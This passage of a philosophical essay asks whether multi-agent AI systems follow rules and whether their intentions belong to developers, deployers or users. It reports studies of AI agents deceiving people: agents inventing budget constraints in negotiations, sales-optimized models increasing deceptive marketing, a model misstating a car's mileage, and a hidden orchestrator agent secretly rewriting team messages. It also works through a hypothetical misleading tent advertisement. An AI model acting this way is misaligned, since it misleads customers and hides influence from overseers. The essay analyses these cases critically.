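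Suppose the agents can amend the rule. After the reviewer has approved forty vaccine orders in a row, the sourcing agent proposes exempting vaccines, and three of the four agents vote in favour. An ordering agent that then pays $6,000 for vaccines can cite the amendment. But a further rule must establish that three votes out of four are enough, and the chain's managers will probably have set that rule. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes higher-order rules that control how agents make and repeal ordinary rules and are harder to change.

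Rules that agents adopt can also become code. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents vote on laws written as short computer programs, which their environment then runs. An agent may therefore have chosen a rule that it can't break. Acceptance of a rule seems to depend more on who made it than on what enforces it.

### Mechanism or policy

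One can argue that a hard-coded approval rule gives the purchase system a mechanism but no policy. The agents would conform to the rule just as regularly if none of them had any information about it, and in that case none of them would accept it in Hart's sense. Similarly, a microwave oven doesn't run with its door open, but no one thinks the oven has a policy on open doors. The manufacturer has that policy and installed a switch to carry it out.

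The opposing argument is that companies hard-code their own rules too. Many use payment software that blocks large payments until two people have authorized them, and a clerk who tries to pay alone gets an error message. Such a company still has a policy on double authorization, and the software is evidence that it takes the policy seriously. Similarly, a man who puts his biscuits in a box with a time lock shows that he means to eat fewer of them, and the rule is still his even though he can't break it until the lock opens.

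A defender of the first view can answer that people at the company chose the software, explain it to new staff and would have it repaired, and that the policy consists in what these people do, with the software only as their tool. This answer seems right about companies, but it also implies that the veterinary chain can have a policy on approvals, since its managers relate to the payment program in the same way. It remains doubtful whether the four agents, considered without the managers, have a policy of their own.

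A functionalist will say that this depends on what the rule does. The payment program filters the agents' options, as a plan should. But plans also lead people to look for new means when something interferes, and the program does nothing if a software update deletes the check. The chain could test what maintains the rule by switching the check off for a day and sending the ordering agent a $6,400 order that the reviewer hasn't seen. If the agent pays, only the code was maintaining the rule. If it holds the order and asks for the reviewer's approval, something besides the code guided it, although this might still be Sellars's trained pattern.

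Hard-coding a rule doesn't prevent an agent from following it. On a chess website that rejects illegal moves, a beginner may try to move a rook diagonally and see it spring back, while a master never tries. Both complete only legal moves, but only the master can be said to know and follow the rule.

Hard-coding is also less of a problem for French's procedural test than for his policy test. If a board's voting software ignores a director's second vote, the result is still the board's decision. But the policy test concerns why the organization decided as it did, and a block on unapproved payments doesn't explain why the chain wanted an autoclave.

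The designers of multi-agent systems often want rules that don't depend on agents accepting them. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes an older tradition of "electronic institutions", software that enforces rules on agents whatever is going on inside them. It adds that researchers in this tradition claimed this independence on the basis of their designs, and that any verification was formal. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* concedes that any interlock can block an action, but holds that its proposed verifier should also give agents reasons and allow for appeals and remedies. An agent would have some use for the rule as a reason if it could appeal against a blocked payment, but not if the payment were simply blocked.

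### Conventions that emerge among agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) investigated whether agents can arrive at shared conventions that nobody gives them. In most of its experiments, 24 agents running on the same language model played a naming game. In each step, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included a record of its last five encounters, but not the fact that it belonged to a larger population.

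Agents running on each of the four models tested reached a shared convention. They did so by the fifteenth round on three of the models and took longer only on the oldest, Llama 2. Agents also agreed on a letter in populations of up to 200, and when they had 26 letters to choose from.

Individual agents' preferences didn't fully explain which letters became conventions. When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 51 per cent of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. By the third encounter they chose it 56 per cent of the time, because they responded differently to equivalent histories involving the two letters, and populations tended to settle on M. This is a modest example of a group tendency that testing agents individually wouldn't reveal.

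Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival letter. If there were enough of them, the rest switched to it. The share required ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. With Llama 3.1, the population abandoned its weaker convention even without such agents.

These conventions are closer to Hart's habits than to his rules. After a mismatch in their first encounter, the Llama 3.1 agents switched letters about 97 per cent of the time. They adjusted to their partners, whereas someone who accepts a rule might think the partner had made a mistake. The experiment gave them no way to express such a criticism, so it can't show that they wouldn't have made one. The prompt asked each model, as an outside observer, to predict a player's next move, which is the position of Hart's man at the traffic light.

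A more favourable interpretation draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that conventions solve coordination problems and persist because people repeat what worked before. The agents in the naming game did much the same. *Rule-following as Coordination* argues that Lewis's account points to a possible origin for the normative force of rules. If so, the game may show an early stage of rule-following. But Ashery and colleagues used arbitrary letters, random pairings and models that developers have since replaced, and they recommend testing more realistic conventions and social networks.

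### Rules from a hidden orchestrator

Agents can't accept a structure they don't know about, but it can still affect them. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran 365 simulations of groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some groups had a visible leader and some had none. In others, one agent secretly edited and redistributed messages, which the other four received as announcements that "Team policy has been updated". In half the conditions, every agent's prompt also included a long list of ethical principles and an instruction to check each response against it.

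In the first task, an automated system made increasingly coercive demands of the groups, such as choosing a member to expel into the cold. The agents could speak publicly or write private monologues. Fukui combined the share of monologue with counts of certain protective and sexual keywords into a "dissociation index". Among groups with the ethical principles, those with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.975 standard deviations higher than those with a visible leader (95 per cent confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55).

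The largest effect was one Fukui had not planned to test. Hidden orchestrators used monologue for 44 per cent of their actions, compared with 11 per cent for the workers in the same groups, a standardized difference of 3.56. But the orchestrators' prompt told them that other members could not directly see their statements, which is an obvious reason to speak less in public. Their monologues also counted towards the group's index, so the same instruction may explain part of the main result. The instruction doesn't directly explain why the workers wrote more monologue than agents in leaderless groups, a smaller difference of 0.50.

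In the second task, the agents reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group, whatever its structure, found at least one, and Fukui concludes that the distortion was invisible in the agents' output. The task was too easy to test this well. The keyword-based scoring also registered at least one hit in all 60 runs on specifications without planted errors, though it registered fewer on average.

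Fukui acknowledges that all the main data in his study come from one model, that nobody systematically checked the keyword measures against human judgement, and that he registered his hypotheses after collecting the data for the first task, though before analysing any of it. The study is therefore weak evidence about anything like an agent's state of mind.

A worker that reads "Team policy has been updated" can accept the update as a standard while being wrong about who made it, much as an employee can accept a rule that she wrongly attributes to the board. The ethical principles also reduced the number of words that Fukui counts as signs of deliberation by about one standard deviation, which he takes as a sign of surface compliance. On Pettit's account it could equally be standby control, since his cowboy may still be watching the herd when he says nothing about it.

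### Agents that criticize, punish and amend

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents share a fishery that they can exhaust. After each catch they discuss possible laws, write them as programs and vote on those that pass a technical check. The laws can penalize large catches, transfer resources or expel an agent. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which all five agents survived was 22.5 percentage points higher with lawmaking than without it. This advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to keep all five alive.

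Because the environment enforces these laws, an agent's compliance is no evidence that it follows them. The drafting and voting are better evidence, especially if an agent votes for a penalty that it is likely to suffer itself. But it might vote that way only because it predicts that the law will help it survive, which doesn't require it to regard overfishing as wrong by the group's standard.

In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents read the rules and decide whether to obey them. In a game about contributing to a common fund, one group deliberated and adopted a rule that everyone must contribute at least 1 per cent of their wealth each round. An automated search from outside the group instead produced a rule telling each player to spend a token punishing anyone who had contributed less than 10. The paper concludes that self-governing agents are reluctant to make rules that punish their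 own members.

That reluctance doesn't show that the agents failed to accept their rules. Members of a tennis club can take its dress code seriously without fining anyone. And an agent prompted to punish free riders may be following that instruction without accepting the standard they broke. Unprompted criticism would be better evidence of acceptance. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes agents that challenge risky proposals and caution their peers against violating norms, but calls this behaviour unreliable and inconsistent unless formal institutions support it.

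Even unprompted criticism has more than one explanation, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people criticize one another for breaking rules. If the ordering agent writes "you should have sent this to the reviewer first", it may be applying the approval rule, or it may be producing the kind of remark that usually follows such a mistake. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) argues that whether its own trained agents follow a rule or only act in accordance with it depends on one's philosophical commitments, because the structural facts are the same either way.

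The chain could test some of the relevant facts about the purchasing agents, however. It could change the limit from $5,000 to $8,000 in the ordering agent's prompt. If the agent then pays a $6,000 order without approval and objects to an unapproved one for $9,000, its criticism depends on the rule. If it still objects to the $6,000 order and cites the old limit, the reason it gives isn't what guides it. The chain could also check whether the agent reports its own violations as readily as the sourcing agent's, and whether it still objects when breaking the rule would get a clinic its autoclave sooner.

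An agent could pass all these tests and still lack what some philosophers require. Strudler requires a will with some connection to the group's aims, and Velasquez requires consciousness. Hart's requirement, acceptance, is harder to apply because he described it through what people do and say about a rule, and had no reason to ask whether the same conduct would be enough in something other than a person.

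## Whether a multi-agent system's intentions are those of its developers, deployers or users

Velasquez holds that intention requires consciousness, which the people who build and use AI agents have even if the agents do not. A reductionist will therefore look among these people for any intention that a multi-agent system seems to have. The candidates are usually the company that develops the language model, whoever writes the orchestration software that connects the agents, the business that deploys the system by writing the agents' roles, and the user who gives it a goal. One party can be more than one of these, as when a business writes its own orchestration software.

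### A message nobody asked for

Suppose a camping shop uses four agents to advertise to its customers. One collects facts about a product, one chooses whom to contact, one drafts the message, and one checks and sends it. The sales manager asks the system to sell the last 400 tents of a certain model by the end of August. According to the manufacturer, the tent's fabric survived winds of 90 km/h in a laboratory, but its poles bend at 50 km/h. The first agent records only "fabric wind test: 90 km/h". The drafting agent tries several versions of the message on small groups of customers and keeps the one that sells best, which says the tent has passed a 90 km/h wind test and is safe on any mountain. The checking agent's instructions mention only prices and spelling, so it sends the message to 20,000 people.

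The message is misleading whether or not anybody meant it to be. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) keeps these questions apart when it examines customer-support agents. It gives a language model the true policy and what the customer is owed, and asks it to report any false claims by the agent without speculating about intent. Finding an owner for the intention to mislead takes more than this:

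| Candidate | What it contributed | What it would have to have intended |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | A model that can write persuasively | That the model mislead people when this helps to sell something |
| Author of the orchestration software | The procedure for trying out several versions | That misleading versions win if they sell better |
| Camping shop | The four roles, including what the checking agent checks | That misleading claims get through |
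| Sales manager | The goal of selling 400 tents | That customers believe something false about the tent, if that is what it takes |

None of the candidates needed to know about this claim. A general intention can cover cases nobody imagined, as the lender's policy covered the beekeeper. So the developer can't clear itself just by saying it had never heard of the shop. But there may be evidence that it had no such general intention. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published specification for its models emphasizes honesty, and that people expect a general-purpose assistant to help them make an informed decision but a merchant's representative to help the merchant. A shop that uses a general-purpose model as a salesman may therefore be giving it an aim that its developer did not. But the published specification is only weak evidence of what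 the developer intends, just as Volkswagen's declarations to regulators were. How the developer responds when it learns that its model misleads customers would be better evidence.

A developer, deployer or user might have foreseen a system's deception without intending it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to compete for customers in a simulated market. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and such behaviour emerged even when the models were explicitly told to remain truthful. A developer who knew this and still selected messages by their sales would have foreseen some deception. But if he would have been equally happy for honest messages to be selected, he did not intend the deception, just as the driver in Harman's example did not intend to scratch the next car.

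Lawyers sometimes count such results as intended anyway. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses attributing an intention to an AI system through its designer's indirect intent, which covers the likely side effects of what the designer directly intends. It criticizes the European Union's AI Act for going further, so that a developer can be said to intend an outcome merely because it was foreseeable. This is too broad as an account of intention, because people often fail to foresee what they could have foreseen.

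It would be much more plausible to attribute the intention to the shop or its manager if the instructions had invited deception. In a test from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a model playing the seller of a used car told a buyer that the car had done 90,000 km, when it had done 150,000. The model had a strong incentive to sell and instructions that the paper classes as permissive, and the car's listing already gave the lower figure. In a real sale, people would first suspect whoever wrote the listing. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) similarly reserves the term "intentional harm" for cases where an operator uses an agent to cause or facilitate the harm, as in a romance scam. An unexpected consequence of a legitimate task, such as selling tents, doesn't qualify.

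If none of the four candidates meant to mislead anybody, a reductionist should say that the deception was unintended, as with the six managers and their advertisement. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) takes a reductive view of AI in general, holding that people outside an AI system set its "intentions" and that its output is primarily the result of design decisions, including random factors and errors. But designers do not intend their errors. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which asks whether a language model could write law, considers whether the model's output might get an intention from the person who operates or created the model, provided that intention is "of the right kind". The sales manager's wish to sell tents is the wrong kind of intention to account for the deception, because it explains why there was a message but not why the message was misleading.

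### What makes reduction easier or harder

Tracing intentions to individuals, as reductionists do, is in one respect easier for a multi-agent system than for a company, because one person can write the system's whole structure. If the shop's owner wrote every role, rule and goal, an investigator could question her and read her drafts. No founder writes a whole company this way, because employees bring their own habits and ambitions. The owner can also copy the system for another shop or delete it. If the system had its own intention to sell tents, a hundred copies would presumably have a hundred such intentions. It seems simpler to attribute one intention to the owner and treat the copies as her tools.

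These powers don't show that she intends everything the system does. A dog's owner can train it and have it put down, but that doesn't mean he intended it to bite the postman. A functionalist can also accept that there are a hundred short-lived intentions, if each copy would look for new ways to sell its tents when the old ones failed.

It is harder to reduce a system's intentions to those of the people behind it when the agents fill in a plan as they go. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. One agent had instructions to minimize cost, keep its options open and obtain the source code, and the other to maximize revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. The agents invented budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints that their instructions neither contained nor called for them to make up. The evidence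 is rough, because Gervais and Nay don't say how often each tactic occurred and because an AI agent, Claude Code, designed, ran and first evaluated the experiment with minimal human steering. But the example shows how someone can intend an agent to save money without intending the lie it tells to do so.

The people who wrote the structure may also be strangers to one another. The six managers at least worked for one company, but the developer of the camping shop's model may never have heard of the volunteers who wrote the shop's orchestration software. Such strangers can hardly have a shared intention in Bratman's sense.

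Even within one company, the people who build a multi-agent system may not have planned its structure together. Reid and colleagues describe departments that automate their work separately and then need their agents to cooperate. For example, an agent that processes new employees may have to arrange computer access with one agent and pay with another. They warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. The same seems true of honesty. The camping shop's first agent wrote an accurate note, and although the drafting agent exaggerated, it had no information about the poles.

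### Whether theories of corporate agency carry over

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, respond to scholars who cite corporate responsibility to defend the responsibility of robots. They argue that the comparison fails because a corporation, unlike an AI agent, consists of agents and acts only through them. Many arguments about blaming companies depend on companies having such members. For instance, punishing a company may push its members to reform it, or it may hurt innocent employees, but an AI agent has no members who could reform it or be hurt.

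Velasquez, the coauthor, traced every corporate act to human beings, but he and Bhargava do not trace an AI agent's acts to its programmers in the same way. They say that programmers are responsible for creating the agent, but that it then acts "by itself and through itself." This makes it harder to extend Velasquez's reduction of corporate intentions to AI systems. If he is right about both corporations and AI agents, the four candidates may be answerable for building and using the camping shop's system without its message being their act.

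Bhargava and Velasquez illustrate the difference with a program that approves mortgages in a racist pattern. Its programmer was a racist when he wrote it and later abandoned those beliefs, but the program kept working the same way. By contrast, they argue, if all the members of a racist company reformed, they would begin to remove its racist policies. That is true only of policies the members know about. The home insurer's present directors had never heard of its rule about house numbers, which, like the mortgage program, no longer reflects what anyone wants.

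They also identify a gap in theories such as French's. Even if a company can intend something and one of its members then does it, it doesn't follow that the company did it. They imagine a Mafia boss who plans to murder a man called Sollozo at a wedding. Before he can act, the toddler in his arms, who has been given a real gun by accident, shoots Sollozo dead. The boss intended Sollozo's death but did not murder him. A theory of corporate agency must therefore explain how the company's intention brought about what the member did.

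French can give part of this explanation, because the boss's plan did not reach the toddler by anything like the route a company's rules lay down. Bhargava and Velasquez anticipate this kind of answer and object that a company can't really order its members to act when the members giving the order are the ones whose attitudes went into its decision. But their objection is weaker against French, who locates the company's reasons in its policies, than against a theory that builds corporate attitudes out of members' attitudes.

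The strongest objection to their main argument is that a multi-agent system does consist of agents and act through them. They informally define an AI agent as a human-made device that perceives its environment and decides for itself what to do there, with some degree of intelligence or rationality. Each of the camping shop's four agents seems to fit. The system is then more like a company than like the single robot in their argument, and the gap about intention reappears. Even if the system somehow had the aim of misleading customers, that aim would have to have produced the drafting agent's sentence.

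Bhargava and Velasquez could reply that these four are not agents in the relevant sense, because nobody can deter them or make them suffer. That would protect their conclusion about responsibility, but it would not show that French's account of intention fails to apply here. His account requires members who carry out procedures, whether or not punishment can hurt them.

### Legal intent and liability

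Gervais and Nay avoid asking what goes on inside an AI system. They hold that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility and has never treated it as simply a description of someone's state of mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man claimed he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke, but the court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed an intention to sell. American statutes also recognize contracts that software makes without human review, and Gervais and Nay argue that the intention behind these contracts comes from the decision to deploy the software.

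On their view, the law should attribute what AI systems do to human or corporate principals, and divide responsibility among developers, deployers, users and those who integrate the systems into a business. Principals answer for more when their instructions are broader. A shop that told its agents simply to sell tents would struggle to disown the message, because the law generally holds principals responsible for their agents' misrepresentations within the scope of the agents' authority.

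One objection is that this treats AI systems as persons under another name. Gervais and Nay reply that a system's conduct can count as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another, that responsibility stays with the principal, and that the system gains no rights. This answers the objection well, but it also shows how little they say about intention in French's sense. They list opacity among the factors that favour treating a system's conduct as intentional, because it may be impossible to prove a specific human intention if nobody can reconstruct what the system did. Opacity may be a good reason to hold somebody liable, but it can't be evidence that anyone intended the result. If it were, a lift accident would be stronger evidence of intended harm the less the engineers understood the fault.

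The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, instead view AI programs as risky agents that have no intentions. The law can hold the people behind such programs to a standard of reasonable conduct. If this standard makes the shop liable for the misleading message, there is less need to say that anybody intended it. Gervais and Nay worry that each person will otherwise use the system's autonomy as an excuse, but a duty to take reasonable care also removes that excuse.

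*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies principal-agent theory, which covers relationships such as employer and employee, to chains of delegation, mainly under American law. A principal may be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or supervising it badly. In a system with a head agent and several subordinate ones, the principal has less control over the subordinates and is more open to manipulation by the head agent. Making only the head agent's provider liable would give nobody a reason to improve the subordinates. Where a court can't separate the causes of a harm, it may hold each party liable for all of it.

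The main difficulty with this analysis is that a principal-agent relationship normally requires both parties to consent, and Gabison and Xian accept that language-model agents can't truly do so. If so, the shop may be closer to someone using a product than to an employer. They acknowledge this and also discuss product liability, since courts might treat an AI agent as a product or as a service. Their rules also divide liability in ways that make no sense for intention. Four parties can each owe the whole cost of a customer's collapsed tent, but it doesn't follow that all of them, or any of them, intended it to collapse.

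*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead separates the language model from the software that coordinates it with its tools, and holds that software responsible for accepting the model's recommendations, however inappropriate they are. This identifies where someone could have stopped the misleading message. But a program that forwards every draft does so without judging any of them, so the intentions of whoever wrote it still have to be established separately.

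### The system as part of the shop's own structure

The intentions need not belong to individuals. The four agents could occupy positions in the camping shop's decision structure, alongside the sales manager and the accountant. Their outputs might then express the shop's intentions, even if the agents have none of their own. None of these authors applies French's tests in this way, so what follows is an inference from his position and the objections to it.

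Someone with authority under rules that people at the shop accept would first have to ratify the message. The sales manager might approve each message herself, or the directors might authorize in advance any message that passes the checking agent. Companies often approve messages in advance because their boards can't review each one, but the approval has to cover the kind of message sent. If the directors authorized only reminders about unpaid bills and an employee connected the system to the advertising list without permission, the tent message would fail the procedural test.

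People at the shop would also have to treat the system's outputs as the shop's own. If the system offers a customer a free groundsheet, the warehouse should send one without asking whether a human agreed. Somebody must also be able to withhold or withdraw the authorization. This is easiest where the shop controls how all the agents are set up, a situation Reid and colleagues call governed. If the developer replaces the model overnight and the new one writes wilder claims, the shop's old authorization may still make the messages the shop's, but it is poor evidence that the shop intended the change.

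Ratification would make sending the message the shop's act, just as the vote made joining the cartel Gulf's act. The policy test is harder to pass. The shop's policy of selling its stock explains why it advertised the tents, so it can have sent the advertisement intentionally without intentionally misleading anyone. The deception would also be intentional only if some policy or plan of the shop's explained why the message was misleading.

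Such a policy need not appear in any prompt. Suppose the checking agent used to compare every claim with the manufacturer's data and rejected a third of the drafts. The sales manager then removed this check, with the directors' approval, because the rejected drafts sold better. The shop might only have foreseen that customers would be misled, like the college that removed its enrolment safeguards. But if it restored the false claims whenever an agent corrected them, it intended to mislead. A reductionist can still trace this plan to the manager and the directors, but they may have known nothing about tent poles.

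The shop's response to complaints would also be evidence. Suppose a customer writes in September that her tent collapsed in a moderate wind. If the shop withdraws the claim, writes to the other buyers and has the checking agent compare claims with the data again, the August message looks like a departure from its policy. If it keeps the message and uses it for its other tents, it probably intends to mislead from then on. As with Air New Zealand, that later intention would not make the August message intentional.
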